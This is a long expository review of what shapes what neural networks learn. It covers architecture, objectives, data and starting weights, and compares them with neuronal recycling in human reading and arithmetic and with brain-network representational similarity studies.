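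The sequence-to-sequence transformers also differed in architecture, because they had a separate encoder and decoder. To isolate the objective, Ahuja and colleagues used the same type of network as for next-word prediction but left the statement out of the loss. On German questions and on passives, this version did as well as full next-word prediction in some settings. The objective clearly matters, but how much depends on the task.

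Whether a network learns the phrase-structure rule also depends on the data. In *Sometimes I am a Tree*, Qin, Saphra and Alvarez-Melis (2024) kept the transformer and next-word prediction the same and changed only the statements that the network had to copy. The important statements were *centre-embedded*, meaning that a clause interrupts the main clause, as "who doesn't sing" does in the walrus example. Without any of these, all 50 networks failed to learn the rule. When all the statements to copy were centre-embedded, the networks strongly favoured the rule. None of these statements shows how to form a question. They probably matter because a network that has to predict every word needs some way to connect "walrus" with a verb several words later.

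Qin and colleagues also tried mixtures. With some of them, runs that differed only in their random seed ended with different rules. The runs that stabilized scored close to either 100 or 0 per cent, while the others kept switching between the rules. Every network was perfect on the ordinary test sentences, so a developer who looked only at those scores could not have told which rule a network had learned or that two copies differed.

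### Architecture again

DuSell and Cotterell (2025) then showed in *Bearing Syntactic Fruit with Stack-Augmented Neural Networks* that a change of design, adding a *stack* to transformers, can produce the preference without parse trees, pretraining or unusually long training. A stack is a memory in which the last item added is the first removed, which suits nested phrases. When "who doesn't sing" interrupts the sentence, the network can leave the unfinished main clause on the stack and return to it afterwards, without being told when to do so.

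The networks compared had about 200,000 weights each. An ordinary transformer produced the whole question correctly 0.5 per cent of the time, and the best transformer with a stack 32 per cent. On the tense task, the stack raised the share of correct sentences from 15 to 42 per cent, but the network still tended to make the verb agree with the nearest noun. So architecture had a real effect, though a weaker and less consistent one than supplying the correct trees.

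McCoy and colleagues' comparison was sound, because the designs did differ when the objective and data were held fixed. The later experiments undermine only the further inference that a network *needs* a tree-shaped design to prefer phrase structure. Each changed the starting weights, the length of training or the objective, which the first experiment had held fixed, and the preference appeared in an ordinary network. Next-word prediction isn't enough by itself either, since it failed to produce the preference in all 50 runs without centre-embedded sentences. The factors interact, so no fixed percentage of the result belongs to architecture. A claim that an architecture can't learn something needs to state the objective, data and length of training for which it holds.

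### Languages that no one speaks

A related debate concerns "impossible" languages, which break rules that all human languages seem to follow. In 2024 Kallini and colleagues found that small transformers learned English more efficiently than impossible languages made by altering it. This contradicts the claim by Chomsky and others that language models learn impossible languages as easily as real ones, and that we can therefore learn nothing from them about the human capacity for language. In *Language models as tools for investigating the distinction between possible and impossible* (2025), Kallini and Potts propose refining the architecture step by step until it separates possible from impossible languages better.

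Later results conflict. *Biasless Language Models Learn Unnaturally* (2025) compared several real languages with altered versions of each and found that ease of learning did not separate the real languages from the altered ones. *Studies with impossible languages falsify LMs as models of human language* (2025) reviews the literature and concludes that models often learn many impossible languages just as well as real ones. But people may also be able to do this. *You Can't Fight in Here! This is BBS!* (2026), which shares authors with the 2024 study, points to an experiment in which people learned an impossible version of Italian about as accurately and quickly as the real language.

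The pattern of difficulty is more informative than a yes-or-no answer. In *Scaling Makes It Possible*, Jia, Zhang and colleagues (2026) measured *perplexity*, which is e raised to the average loss per token, or roughly the number of options a model is choosing between. The table gives the increase in perplexity over ordinary English.

| Change to English | GPT-2 (0.1 billion weights) | Llama 3.2 (3 billion weights) |
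|---|---|---|
| Reverse every sentence | +1.1% | −0.5% |
| Put the verb's number marker four words late | +32.9% | +13.2% |
| Scramble words by a fixed rule | +58.3% | +36.6% |
| Scramble words at random | +83.9% | +91.8% |

Reversal hardly matters, even for the small model. It keeps neighbouring words together, while scrambling separates them. This fits the suggestion in *Informational Antilocality and the Locality Bias in LLMs* (2026) that models are biased towards languages in which nearby words help predict one another. Such a bias is soft and could be useful for many things besides language. The same paper reports an objection from Bowers and Mitchell that randomly altered languages lack the kind of structure natural languages have. If so, the difficulty of learning them is weak evidence about any specifically human-like bias.

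Jia and colleagues attribute the shrinking gaps to size, but Llama had also trained on far more text. Within the Qwen2.5 family, the increase for fixed scrambles stayed at about 22 per cent from half a billion weights to seven billion and fell to 17 per cent only at 14 billion. Earlier training may therefore explain much of the difference between GPT-2 and Llama. The order of the training data also matters. *What Kind of Language is Easy to Language-Model Under Curriculum Learning?* (El-Naggar, Kuribayashi and Briscoe, 2026) found that starting with simpler sentences substantially changed which artificial languages a model seemed to prefer. This research mostly compares languages rather than architectures, so it doesn't show how much of the preference for nearby words comes from the architecture.

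### The same bias in four designs

Bencomo and colleagues tested whether starting weights can make up for differences in architecture. They trained 430 models across four architectures. In one task, each object was red or blue, square or triangular, big or small, and striped or solid. The network received some objects labelled according to a hidden concept, such as "red and big", and had to label others.

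Some networks started from random weights and took 200 training steps. Others started from weights that the experimenters had tuned on many similar concepts, along with the step sizes, and took a single step. With ten labelled examples shown as images, the proportion correct was:

| Design | Random start, 200 steps | Learned start, 1 step |
|---|---|---|
| Multilayer perceptron | 0.775 | 0.935 |
| Convolutional network | 0.842 | 0.937 |
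| LSTM | 0.818 | 0.946 |
| Transformer | 0.807 | 0.943 |

When the networks no longer started from random weights, the gap between the best and worst of the four designs shrank from 6.7 percentage points to 1.1, and the convolutional network's lead over the perceptron almost disappeared. All four designs could hold nearly the same inductive bias in their starting weights. If the designs had limited how well a network could learn such concepts from ten examples, the gap should have remained large.

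The learned starting weights helped only on tasks close to the ones used to produce them. In another task, networks had to infer from examples that the answer was the remainder after dividing by some number. The experimenters tuned the starting weights on divisors from 1 to 20, then tested divisors from 21 to 40. All the designs failed on the new divisors, with a mean squared error above 50, compared with below 0.3 on the familiar ones. With 20 examples shown as images, the LSTM's error was 89 from its learned start and 58 from a random start with ten steps, so the earlier training had made it worse. The LSTM still fitted curves like those from its earlier training.

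Architecture mattered more when the earlier training was a poor match for the task. In the handwriting experiment, training first on ancient alphabets alone lowered transformers' scores by 34 points but convolutional networks' scores by only 5. The assumption built into convolution holds for every alphabet, so convolutional networks didn't have to learn it from alphabets that matched the task.

Language models show a similar limit. In *Once a Tree, Always a Tree?*, Yamaguchi, Taniguchi and colleagues (2026) first trained small transformers on one language, with or without sentences whose verb agreement distinguishes a rule based on phrase structure from one based on word order. They then trained them on English without such sentences. Including the sentences in the first stage raised the score on English from 52.8 to 54.5 per cent when the first language was German, and from 56.0 to 61.5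 per cent when it was English. Guessing gives 50 per cent. The transfer failed when both stages used English but the experimenters gave every word a new code number in the second. The networks seem to have carried over patterns tied to particular words, much more than an abstract preference for phrase structure.

### Texture and shape

In *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture* (2019), Geirhos and colleagues made pictures in which shape and texture conflict, such as the outline of a cat filled with elephant skin. When people named either the shape or the texture, they named the shape about 96 per cent of the time. A standard convolutional network trained on ordinary photographs named the shape about 22 per cent of the time.

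Geirhos and colleagues trained the same convolutional architecture on photographs repainted in the styles of random paintings, which made texture a useless clue. The network then chose shape over texture 81 per cent of the time, so the architecture had not forced it to rely on texture, even though a convolutional network starts by examining small patches.

Hermann, Chen and Kornblith (2020), in *The Origins and Prevalence of Texture Bias in Convolutional Neural Networks*, found that changing the architecture or the objective had small, largely independent effects on texture bias. *Data augmentation*, which alters training pictures at random, had a much larger effect. Developers often crop pictures tightly, which can remove a cat's outline but leave plenty of its fur. With gentler crops and added blur, noise and colour distortion, networks classified pictures by shape most of the time.

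An untrained network can already favor some features over others. In *What Shapes Feature Representations?*, Hermann and Lampinen (2020) built artificial pictures in which two features predicted the label equally well. After training, the network mostly represented the feature that a simple readout could extract more easily from the untrained network. How easily a feature can be extracted at that stage depends on the architecture, the random starting weights and the pictures. In some cases, an easy feature suppressed a harder one that predicted the label better.

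If the same thing happens with values, replacing "reject cruel words" with "reject cruelty" will take more than the ten separating examples in the earlier calculation. Cruel words are easy to detect, and a network that already relies on them may be slow to use a better cue.

### From walruses to large models

The question-formation experiments that start from random weights use tiny languages. McCoy and colleagues' language had 75 words, and a typical training set contains 100,000 examples. At this scale, experimenters can remove every question that distinguishes between the rules, which nobody can do reliably for the trillions of words used to train a large language model. Results from networks trained without this evidence may therefore have little bearing on a model whose training data included it thousands of times.

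The small networks also start without pretraining, and the results of Mueller and colleagues suggest that this difference alone can reverse which rule a network learns. We also can't assume that a trend among small networks continues in larger ones. Murty and colleagues found that adding layers first helped and then hurt, so testing only the shallower networks would have led to the wrong prediction for the deeper ones.

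These experiments concern concepts more than values. A network that puts "does" at the front of the question has not chosen between outcomes based on their consequences.

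## How reading and arithmetic reuse older brain circuits

Earlier training can change what an artificial network learns next, and something similar seems to happen in people when they learn to read. People invented writing only about 5,000 years ago, and most could not read until the last few centuries. A brain area for reading has not had time to evolve, yet nearly all skilled readers have one. Neuroscientists call it the *visual word form area*, or word area for short. It lies on the underside of the left half of the brain, in visual cortex that helps to recognise objects, and it responds more strongly to written words than to faces, line drawings or scripts the person can't read. *The reading brain* (Ghuman, Fiez and Boring, 2026) recounts the neurologist Joseph Jules Dejerine's description, from the 1890s, of a patient who could still write but could no longer take in a whole word, and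 so read letter by letter. Damage to the word area causes reading problems of this kind.

### The recycling hypothesis

In 2007 Stanislas Dehaene and Laurent Cohen proposed an explanation that they called *neuronal recycling*. It has three premises:

- Evolution fixes much of the layout of the cortex, and this layout biases what each part can learn. In visual cortex, for example, some parts mainly receive fine detail from the centre of gaze and others mainly receive the edges of the scene.
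- A cultural skill has to find a *neuronal niche*, a circuit whose existing function is close to the new one and which can still change enough to take it on.
- Learning the skill never completely erases the circuit's old organisation, which continues to affect what the person can easily learn.

If the hypothesis is right, a skill should occupy nearly the same place in everyone's brain, whatever their culture. It should also compete for space with the circuit's older function, and be harder to learn the more it differs from that function. Dehaene called this last prediction part of his "First Law" in a contribution to Edge, an online magazine.

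The letters b and d illustrate the prediction about difficulty. A dog facing left is the same animal as a dog facing right, so a visual system benefits from treating mirror images as equivalent. *The impact of learning to read on visual processing* explains that people start out doing this with letters too, and that children learning the Latin alphabet have to stop. The circuit's old function makes it harder to tell b from d, although nearly every child learns to do it.

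The hypothesis also requires that a suitable niche exists before anyone learns to read. *The inferior temporal cortex is a potential cortical precursor of orthographic processing* tested this by recording neurons in the part of the visual cortex that recognises objects, in macaque monkeys that had never learned anything about letters. A simple readout of this activity alone, similar to the probes researchers use on language models, could distinguish words from strings that were not words. The same paper explains that "recycling" in the strict sense applies only if the old function partly survives and constrains what the brain learns most easily, so a skill that fills otherwise unused cortex does not count.

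### What decides where the word area forms

*Built to Adapt* (Hauptman, Liu and Bedny, 2024) reviews evidence that readers of different languages respond to written words in much the same part of the brain, even when their scripts look as different as Chinese and Hebrew. The match is only approximate. Ghuman and colleagues note that the area's position varies considerably between individuals, and that responses to words are more scattered than they appear on maps averaged over many people.

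The location may be shared partly because reading requires fine detail, which favours cortex connected to the centre of gaze. But recognising faces also requires fine detail. Connections to the regions that handle spoken language might explain why written words are processed in one such patch rather than another.

A team led from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) tested this idea by scanning children at age five and again at eight, and published the results in 2016. Fourteen of the children could not read at five, and the patch that later became their word area responded no more to letters than to faces or made-up letters. Eight others could already read at five, and their word areas did respond more to letters, so the method could have detected a preference in the pre-readers if there had been one.

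For eleven of the pre-readers, the team also had usable scans of the brain's long-distance connections at age five. They trained a statistical model on ten of these children to relate the connections of each small piece of cortex to its later response to words. They then used the model to predict the eleventh child's responses, repeating this for each child in turn. The predicted word area was on average 1.3 millimetres from the real one. A child's own early connections also predicted the later pattern of responses better than the other children's average pattern did (a correlation of 0.47 against 0.26). The future word area had stronger connections than the neighbouring face area to regions on the left side of the brain, including parts of the temporal lobe.

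The sample is small, and experience could have shaped these connections, because five-year-olds have listened to speech for years. *Innate connectivity patterns drive the development of the visual word form area* (Li, Osher and colleagues, 2020) therefore studied babies in their first week, who had heard some speech in the womb but had never seen a written word. Activity in their future word area already rose and fell with activity in future language regions, more closely than activity in adjacent visual areas did.

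Learning also changes the connections. *Connectivity of the Human Number Form Area* reports that a distinctive connection between the word area and Broca's area, a region of the frontal lobe involved in speech, appeared at about age six, when reading lessons usually begin, and strengthened until at least age twenty. Early wiring thus seems to determine where the word area forms, and practice then strengthens some of its connections.

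These early connections can't have evolved for reading. Ghuman and colleagues suggest two older uses. One is matching lip movements to speech sounds, which resembles sounding out letters. The other is matching the sight of an object to its name, which resembles recognising a whole word such as "yacht", whose spelling is a poor guide to its sound. On this account, the word area lies where the pathways for these two tasks separate.

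Blind readers of Braille, who read by touch, provide another test. Hauptman and colleagues report that Braille reading activates parts of the same region that sighted readers use. It also activates much of the rest of the visual cortex, and blind readers made mistakes when experimenters disrupted activity there with magnetic pulses. But recent work suggests that the stages of reading follow a different route in people born blind, starting in the cortex for touch and ending in early visual cortex. The location of the word area therefore depends partly on where the information enters the cortex.

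### Does reading displace anything?

*Reading instruction causes changes in category-selective visual cortex* describes competition between words and faces or objects as the core of the recycling hypothesis for reading. There is some evidence for this competition. According to *From Action to Cognition*, faces produce similar responses on both sides of the brain in illiterate adults but a stronger response on the right in readers, as if words had taken up some of the space on the left.

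Studies that follow the same children over time suggest that faces may never have occupied that space. In *The emergence of the visual word form*, Dehaene-Lambertz, Monzalvo and Dehaene (2018) scanned ten six-year-olds six or seven times before and during their first year of school. According to *A unified model for cross-modal plasticity and skill acquisition*, responses to words grew in areas that had earlier responded most to pictures of tools in one study and limbs in another. In the MIT children, the future word area did not respond more to faces than to other images at five, and its response to faces had not changed by eight. Responses to words may have kept responses to faces from spreading into the left side of the brain, rather than displacing them from it.

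These changes don't imply that readers become worse at recognising things. *Does Neuronal Recycling Result in Destructive Competition?* tested whether they do in 97 adults from the same socioeconomic background, some of whom read well, some poorly and some not at all. After adjusting for general cognitive ability and familiarity with tests, it found that reading was associated with better recognition of objects, including faces. The study compared different people, so it can't establish that learning to read caused the difference, but it is strong evidence against the idea that literacy seriously harms face recognition.

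*A cultural side effect* found a narrower drawback of literacy. Adults had to say whether two pictures showed the same object, ignoring which way it faced. Mirror reversal interfered with the judgments of people who could read, but it barely affected illiterate adults when the objects were familiar. Readers had learned to notice the difference between b and d, and they could not entirely ignore mirror reversal in pictures of objects such as cups.

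These findings are consistent if literacy sharpens vision in general and interferes only where reading conflicts with an older visual skill. That would also explain why a large study of children, described in *The impact of learning to read on visual processing*, found no effect of reading on broad tests of visual skill.

### Numbers

Arithmetic looks like a second case of recycling. Babies and many animals can estimate quantities without counting. How well they tell two quantities apart depends on the ratio between them, so 50 dots are as easy to tell from 100 as 5 are from 10, but 90 are hard to tell from 100. In people, this ability relies on the intraparietal sulcus, a fold in the upper back part of the brain that is also active when adults solve equations. Children who estimate well also tend to do better at mathematics later.

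Hauptman and colleagues accept that estimation contributes to arithmetic but doubt that it is enough. Children can estimate from birth, yet they take years to learn what exact number words mean. A classifier trained to identify how many dots a person sees from their brain activity also fails when the person sees digits instead. If the concept of exactly seven were the old estimate of "about seven" with a label attached, the classifier should work on digits too. Arithmetic also draws on general reasoning circuits at the front and upper back of the brain. So does computer programming, which relies on them more than on the language regions even though code is full of English words.

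The visual system also has a number area, which prefers written digits and lies in a different place from the word area. Hannagan and his co-authors (2015) emphasised that both areas appear in the same places across people, fonts and even senses. It would be odd for shape to determine these locations, because a zero looks like the letter O. *A number-form area in the blind* separated shape from meaning. People born blind listened to shapes that a device had converted into music. The same symbol could stand for a letter or a number, as V does in Roman numerals, and the number area responded more when the listeners treated it as a number. The number area's activity was also linked to regions that handle quantity, and the word area's to language regions. As with reading, connections explain the number area's location better than the shape of the symbols.

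### How flexible is the cortex?

In *Neural reuse* (2010), Anderson argued that reuse is far more common than the recycling hypothesis implies. On his account, it is usually easier for evolution to combine existing circuits in a new way than to build new ones. Each circuit keeps a basic operation, its "working", which many different skills use. A new skill may need only new connections between circuits and little change inside them, whereas in Dehaene and Cohen's account the circuit itself changes during learning.

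Anderson reviewed 1,469 brain-imaging experiments in eleven areas of mental life, such as vision, emotion, language and reasoning. A typical region of cortex was active in nine of the eleven. Language, which evolved late, used the most widely scattered regions, as one would expect if it had been assembled from existing parts. He took the scattering as evidence that circuits have fixed biases, because a brain that could train any piece of cortex to do anything would save wiring by keeping the parts of a skill close together. However, activity in the same region doesn't show that two tasks use the same circuit, because each region contains a great many neurons.

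Hauptman and colleagues disagree with him about the fixed operations. They point out that some regions are highly specialised in any one adult, including those for language, but that the same piece of cortex can specialise in different things in different people. In people born blind, some parts of the visual cortex respond to the grammar of sentences and others to the difficulty of arithmetic problems. Nobody has identified a basic operation that would be equally useful for detecting edges and for parsing sentences. Hauptman and colleagues conclude that young cortex can take on a very wide range of functions, and that its connections largely determine which ones it does.

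The rerouting experiments that Bates and colleagues cited showed that auditory cortex can form visual maps, but not that an animal can see with them. In 2000 von Melchner, Pallas and Sur tested this with ferrets whose auditory cortex, on one side of the brain, had received signals from the eye since soon after birth. They first trained the ferrets to respond in one way to sounds and in another to lights, using lights in the part of the visual field processed by the normal side of the brain. They then presented lights in the part processed only by the rewired side, and the ferrets gave the response they had learned for lights. The rewired cortex was an imperfect substitute, though, because its maps were less orderly than those of normal visual cortex.

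The OECS, an encyclopedia of cognitive science, describes a continuing dispute about the visual cortex of blind people. Some researchers think it has changed its function completely, while sceptics think it performs its original computation on input from another sense. The sceptics' view explains well why one area responds to moving objects in sighted people and to moving sounds in blind people, but it has more trouble explaining why the visual cortex of blind people responds to grammar. Both sides can agree that the age at which people lose their sight matters, because those who lose it as adults show much weaker changes.

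Most of this evidence concerns *where* in the brain a skill develops. The wiring could determine the location of the word area to the millimetre without making any script impossible to learn. There is less evidence that the brain limits what people can learn. The clearest example here, confusing b with d, delays children for a while but stops very few from learning to read.

### Networks retrained to read

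Experimenters can carry out the recycling process in artificial networks. In 2021 Hannagan, Agrawal, Cohen and Dehaene trained a convolutional network to classify pictures and then retrained it to recognise written words in different fonts, sizes and cases. A small set of units came to respond mainly to words. Disabling those units impaired the network's reading much more than its recognition of pictures, a little like the damage in Dejerine's patient. The network matched the human word area best when they gave some units favoured connections to the word outputs, which agrees with the finding that connections to language regions predict where the area forms.

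Agrawal and Dehaene (2024), in *Cracking the neural code for word recognition in convolutional neural networks*, examined what such units detect. The words FORM and FROM contain the same letters, so a unit that detects an O anywhere can't distinguish them. A unit that detects an O at one fixed point in the picture can, but it fails when the word appears further to the right. The network's units instead respond to a letter at a certain distance from a blank space. Every printed word has a blank on each side, and these blanks move with the word. Later units combine these signals into a code for a letter's place in the word, such as "O, second from the left".

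Retraining built the new code out of simpler detectors in the network's early layers, some of which respond to coarse patterns and others to fine detail. A convolutional network has no built-in parts for letters or word order, and this one did not need to represent "second from the left" while it was classifying pictures.

However, the simulations don't show that a network has to recycle anything to read. As early as 1989, convolutional networks were learning to read handwritten postcodes from random starting weights. The retrained networks reused their picture detectors because the experimenters had trained them on pictures first. A child can't learn to read from scratch as the 1989 networks did, because she has been looking at objects for years before anybody shows her a letter.

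### From cortex to fine-tuning

By the age of six, the circuit that a child reuses for reading has had years of practice at recognising cups, dogs and faces. Its closest counterpart in AI is therefore a pretrained network at the start of *fine-tuning*, which is further training on a narrower set of examples, and not an untrained network with random weights. Because the circuit reflects this experience as well as the brain's inherited structure, its reuse doesn't show that architecture determines what an AI system can learn.

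| In the child who learns to read | In an artificial network |
|---|---|
| Inherited pathways between regions | Architecture |
| Tuning from years of seeing objects | Starting weights left by pretraining |
| Reading lessons | Fine-tuning data |

The division is not exact, because evolution may also have tuned the circuit before birth. But it shows why we can't use the word area to measure how much an architecture contributes by itself. The word area differs from the rest of the cortex in both wiring and earlier practice, and nobody can hold one fixed while changing the other in people.

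*Mechanism Shift During Post-training from Autoregressive to Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) defines a circuit in a language model as a part of the network's connections that is sufficient to produce a particular behaviour, and notes that such circuits often involve a small fraction of the whole. Researchers can therefore test whether fine-tuning reuses existing circuits, as learning to read seems to, by finding the circuit for a task before fine-tuning and checking whether the model still uses it afterwards.

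*Fine-Tuning Enhances Existing Mechanisms* (Prakash et al., 2024) compared the language model Llama-7B with versions that other developers had fine-tuned, including one trained on arithmetic. Each model read a description of several boxes and had to recall what a given box contained. The fine-tuned versions relied mainly on the same circuit as the original. Running only that circuit in the fine-tuned versions gave better results than running the whole original model, so fine-tuning had improved the circuit's parts without replacing them.

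The original model could already do this task fairly well, which makes reuse more likely. In *Towards Understanding Fine-Tuning Mechanisms of LLMs via Circuit Analysis*, Wang, Hu and colleagues (2025) instead chose mathematical tasks on which fine-tuning brought large gains. The components in the circuits stayed mostly the same during fine-tuning, but the connections between them changed considerably. This looks more like Anderson's account, in which old parts combine in new ways, than like the reuse of a single circuit for a new task.

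A third line of evidence is how small a change can give a model a new skill. In *Task-Specific Skill Localization in Fine-tuned Language Models* (2023), Panigrahi and colleagues copied only about 0.01 per cent of a fine-tuned model's weights into the pretrained original, which then performed the new task at more than 95 per cent of the fine-tuned model's level. So small a change could hardly have built the skill from nothing, so most of what the task required must already have been in the pretrained model.

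All three studies trace the reuse to the starting weights. None of them compares architectures, so they don't show whether a recurrent network would reuse its circuits as much as a transformer. The analogy with the brain also weakens as fine-tuning gets longer. According to the recycling hypothesis, the cortex never completely loses its old organisation. An artificial network's old weights have no such protection unless its developers add it, and a network trained for long enough on new examples alone can lose its earlier skills.

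If fine-tuning for conduct works in the same way, what a model learns will depend on which distinctions it already picked up in pretraining. Suppose a model represents a man beating his brother and a doctor setting a child's broken arm in nearly the same way, as one person hurting another who is crying. Developers who want it to refuse to help with the first but not the second will have to teach it to tell them apart, as a teacher has to teach pupils to tell b from d. The experiments on boxes and mathematics make this plausible, but they did not test anything like a value.

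### Culture shaped to fit the brain

Writing has also adapted to the brain, because people can change a script much faster than evolution can change a brain. Generations of scribes and readers could drop shapes that were hard to recognise and keep those that were easy.

Changizi and colleagues looked for traces of this process in 2006. They classified the ways a few strokes can meet, such as the corner in L, the junction in T and the crossing in X, and counted how often each type occurs. The frequencies were similar in many unrelated writing systems, and they resembled how often edges meet in the same ways in natural scenes. A T-junction, for example, appears wherever one object partly hides another. They also found evidence that the symbols had been shaped to be easy to see, even when that made them harder to write. However, this is a correlation across surviving scripts, and nobody could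 observe the selection directly.

Computer simulations support part of the argument, since networks learn letters more easily after learning simple features from photographs of nature. But this result also suggests that letters may suit any system that has learned the visual features of the natural world, whatever its design. In that case, the scripts would reflect the structure of natural scenes at least as much as anything specific to the brain.

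This kind of selection makes the brain's limits hard to see. If scripts that most children could not learn died out, every script we can study is one that people can learn. The success of readers in all cultures therefore partly reflects which scripts survived, and it is weaker evidence than it seems about whether people could learn a script designed to be difficult.

Training data can carry human constraints into a network that doesn't share them. Most people count in tens, almost certainly because they have ten fingers. A language model has no fingers, but it learns to use decimal numbers because they are common in its training text. Languages also tend to place closely related words near each other, and a common explanation is that this reduces how much listeners have to remember. A transformer needs this help less because it can access any earlier word exactly, but it still learns from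 sentences arranged this way.

Two networks with different architectures might therefore resemble people, and each other, because both learned from things that people made to suit themselves. If so, a resemblance between a network and a brain is weak evidence that they have similar designs.

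## What makes a network's representations resemble the brain's

The activity of networks trained to recognise photographs often resembles activity in the visual cortex of people and monkeys. If only networks with brain-like designs showed this resemblance, architecture would presumably have a strong influence on which distinctions a network learns. But networks with very different designs should resemble the brain about equally if the resemblance comes from the photographs they were trained on. Most of the evidence concerns vision, because researchers can show the same pictures to a person and a network and compare the responses.

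Visual signals first reach the cortex in V1, an area at the back of the brain where many neurons respond to edges at a particular angle. They continue through V2 and V4 to the inferior temporal cortex (IT), where many neurons respond to whole objects such as faces. In monkeys, researchers usually record from these areas with electrodes. In people, they mostly use functional MRI (fMRI), which tracks blood oxygen in small blocks of brain called *voxels*. Magnetoencephalography (MEG), which measures the brain's magnetic fields from outside the head, is more precise than fMRI about when a response happens but less precise about where.

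### Predicting brain activity from a network

*Brain predictivity* is how well a network's activity predicts the brain's responses to the same inputs. Raugel, Szafraniec and colleagues (2026), in *Disentangling the Factors of Convergence Between Brains and DINOv3*, measure it in the usual way. They show n images to a network and to a person. The network's activity fills a table X, with a row for each image and a column for each unit, and the brain's responses fill a table Y, with a row for each image and a column for each voxel. They then look for the table of weights W that minimises

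‖Y − XW‖² + λ‖W‖²

The first term is the squared error of the predictions. The second is a penalty on large weights, and λ sets its strength. This method, called *ridge regression*, uses the penalty because a layer often has more units than there are images, so many choices of W would reproduce the recorded responses exactly, including their noise.

With one unit and one voxel, W is a single number, w = Σxy / (Σx² + λ). Suppose the unit's activity x on three pictures, relative to its average, is −1, 0 and 1, and the voxel's response y, relative to its own average, is −2, 0 and 2. If λ is 0, w = 4/2 = 2 and the predictions are exact. If λ is 2, w = 4/4 = 1 and the predictions are half as large as the recorded responses. The smaller weight fits these three pictures worse, but it may predict a fourth better if the voxel's large responses were partly noise. Researchers choose λ by trying several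 values and checking the predictions on pictures left out of the fitting.

To score the network, they use W to predict the responses to new images and correlate the predictions with the recordings. They usually repeat this for many layers and keep the best-scoring layer for each brain region. Gokce, Tang and Schrimpf (2026), in *Multimodal Scaling Laws for Task & Data-Optimized Models of Visual Cortex*, choose the layer without using the test images, so the choice can't inflate the score.

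Even a perfect model of the brain would not score 1, because the brain responds a little differently each time to the same picture. Gokce and colleagues therefore divide each correlation by a *noise ceiling*, an estimate of the highest correlation a model could reach given this variation. With a ceiling of 0.5, a correlation of 0.4 becomes 0.8. Raugel and colleagues don't make this adjustment, and they average their correlations over many voxels, so their scores look much lower and we can't compare the two sets of scores directly.

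### Comparing which images count as alike

The other common measurement, *representational similarity analysis*, tests whether images that produce similar activity in a network also produce similar activity in a brain region. For each pair of images, the researcher correlates the two patterns of activity and subtracts the result from 1. The table of these numbers for all pairs is a *dissimilarity matrix*. The researcher makes one matrix for the network and one for the brain region, then correlates their entries.

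Suppose the images are a white cat, a black dog and a white teapot, and a layer of network A has three units. Their activity is (3, 1, 2) for the cat, (3, 2, 1) for the dog and (1, 3, 2) for the teapot. Subtracting the average of 2 gives (1, −1, 0) for the cat and (1, 0, −1) for the dog. The products of matching entries add up to 1, and the squares of each pattern's entries add up to 2, so the correlation is 1/(√2 × √2) = 0.5 and the dissimilarity is 1 − 0.5 = 0.5. The teapot's pattern becomes (−1, 1, 0), the opposite of the cat's, so their correlation is −1 and their dissimilarity is 2. The dog and the teapot have a correlation of −0.5 and a dissimilarity of 1.5.

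| Pair | Network A | Network B | Brain region |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cat and dog | 0.5 | 1.5 | 0.4 |
| Cat and teapot | 2.0 | 0.5 | 1.2 |
| Dog and teapot | 1.5 | 2.0 | 1.1 |
| Correlation with the brain region | 0.98 | −0.30 | |

Network B responds mainly to colour, so its activity is similar for the white cat and the white teapot. The two animals produce the most similar activity in the brain region, as they do in network A. Three pairs are far too few for a real comparison. Storrs, Kietzmann and colleagues (2021), in *Diverse Deep Neural Networks All Predict Human IT Well, After Training and Fitting*, used 62 pictures of objects, which make 1,891 pairs.

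The two measurements can disagree. Imagine a layer with a thousand units that respond to colour and ten that distinguish animals from other things. A regression can give the ten units large weights and mostly ignore the rest, so the layer may predict an animal-sensitive voxel well. In the dissimilarity matrix every unit counts equally, so differences in colour outweigh the difference between animals and other things. *Representation Biases* (2026) explains that networks of several designs do represent some features more strongly than others, for reasons such as how simple or common a feature is, and that this can distort comparisons with brains. A poor match between matrices is therefore weak evidence that the network lacks a distinction that the brain makes.

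### The case for the training images

In 2014 Yamins, Hong and colleagues compared many convolutional networks and found that the more accurately a network recognised objects, the better it predicted responses in monkey inferior temporal (IT) cortex, though nobody had trained the networks to imitate neurons. *Only Brains Align with Brains* (Höfling, Tangemann and colleagues, 2026) traces today's large comparisons of networks with brains to this work. The 2014 results suggested that learning the right task makes a network brain-like, but they couldn't show whether convolution was also necessary, because all the networks used it.

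Later networks recognised images well without convolution, which made it possible to test whether convolution makes a network's representations more like the brain's. Conwell et al. (2021), in *What Can 5.17 Billion Regression Fits Tell Us About Artificial Models*, compared how well 72 networks predicted fMRI responses in 16 regions of the human visual system. Removing convolution made very little difference, but the training task made a clear difference. Networks did relatively well if they had learned to sort pictures into categories, or if their training was *self-supervised*, meaning that the objective needs no human labels. For example, the objective might reward a network for responding similarly to two crops of the same photograph.

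In a larger study, *A large-scale examination of inductive biases shaping high-level visual representation*, Conwell, Prince and colleagues (2024) drew on 224 models to compare groups that differed in one respect and were otherwise as alike as possible. The choice of training images had the largest and most consistent effect on how well a model predicted brain activity. Convolutional networks and transformers predicted it almost equally well, as did networks trained on pictures alone and networks trained to match pictures with captions. This is consistent with the earlier result from Storrs and colleagues, whose nine convolutional designs all predicted human IT well after the experimenters had trained them and fitted their features to the brain data.

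Human judgements support the same conclusion, and collecting them doesn't require brain recordings. Muttenthaler, Dippel and colleagues (2023), in *Human alignment of neural network representations*, used tests in which people see three objects and pick the odd one out. To get a network's answer, researchers can find the two objects that produce the most similar activity and take the third as the odd one out. In the example above, this gives the teapot for network A, which most people would probably pick too, and the dog for network B. Architecture and size had essentially no effect on how often networks agreed with people, while the training data and objective had a much larger effect. The networks represented some human concepts well, such as food and animals, and others badly, such as things associated with royalty. *Characterizing Universal Object Representations Across Vision Models*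 (2026) likewise describes earlier work as showing that data and objective often matter more than architecture for similarity to both brains and behaviour.

### Networks that nobody has trained

If the training images explain the resemblance, a network with random weights should not resemble the brain much. Kazemian, Elmoznino and Bonner (2025), in *Convolutional architectures are cortex-aligned de novo*, tested this with untrained convolutional networks, transformers and fully connected networks. They enlarged each network's last layer until it had orders of magnitude more random features (ScienceBlog, *Brain-Like AI Emerges Without Training Data in New Study*). They then fitted a linear map from these features to recordings from V4 and IT in macaques, and to fMRI responses from early, middle and high-level visual areas in people.

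Transformers and fully connected networks improved a little as the last layer grew, but convolutional networks improved much more. The best convolutional networks combined pooling, which merges the responses at neighbouring positions, with a growing number of features at each position and a nonlinear step between layers. In monkey IT, some of them rivalled AlexNet, a 2012 image classifier trained on over a million labelled photographs. In people, they came close to AlexNet in early visual areas and reached about 70 per cent of its performance in higher ones. Transformers and fully connected networks with as many features remained substantially weaker in all areas.

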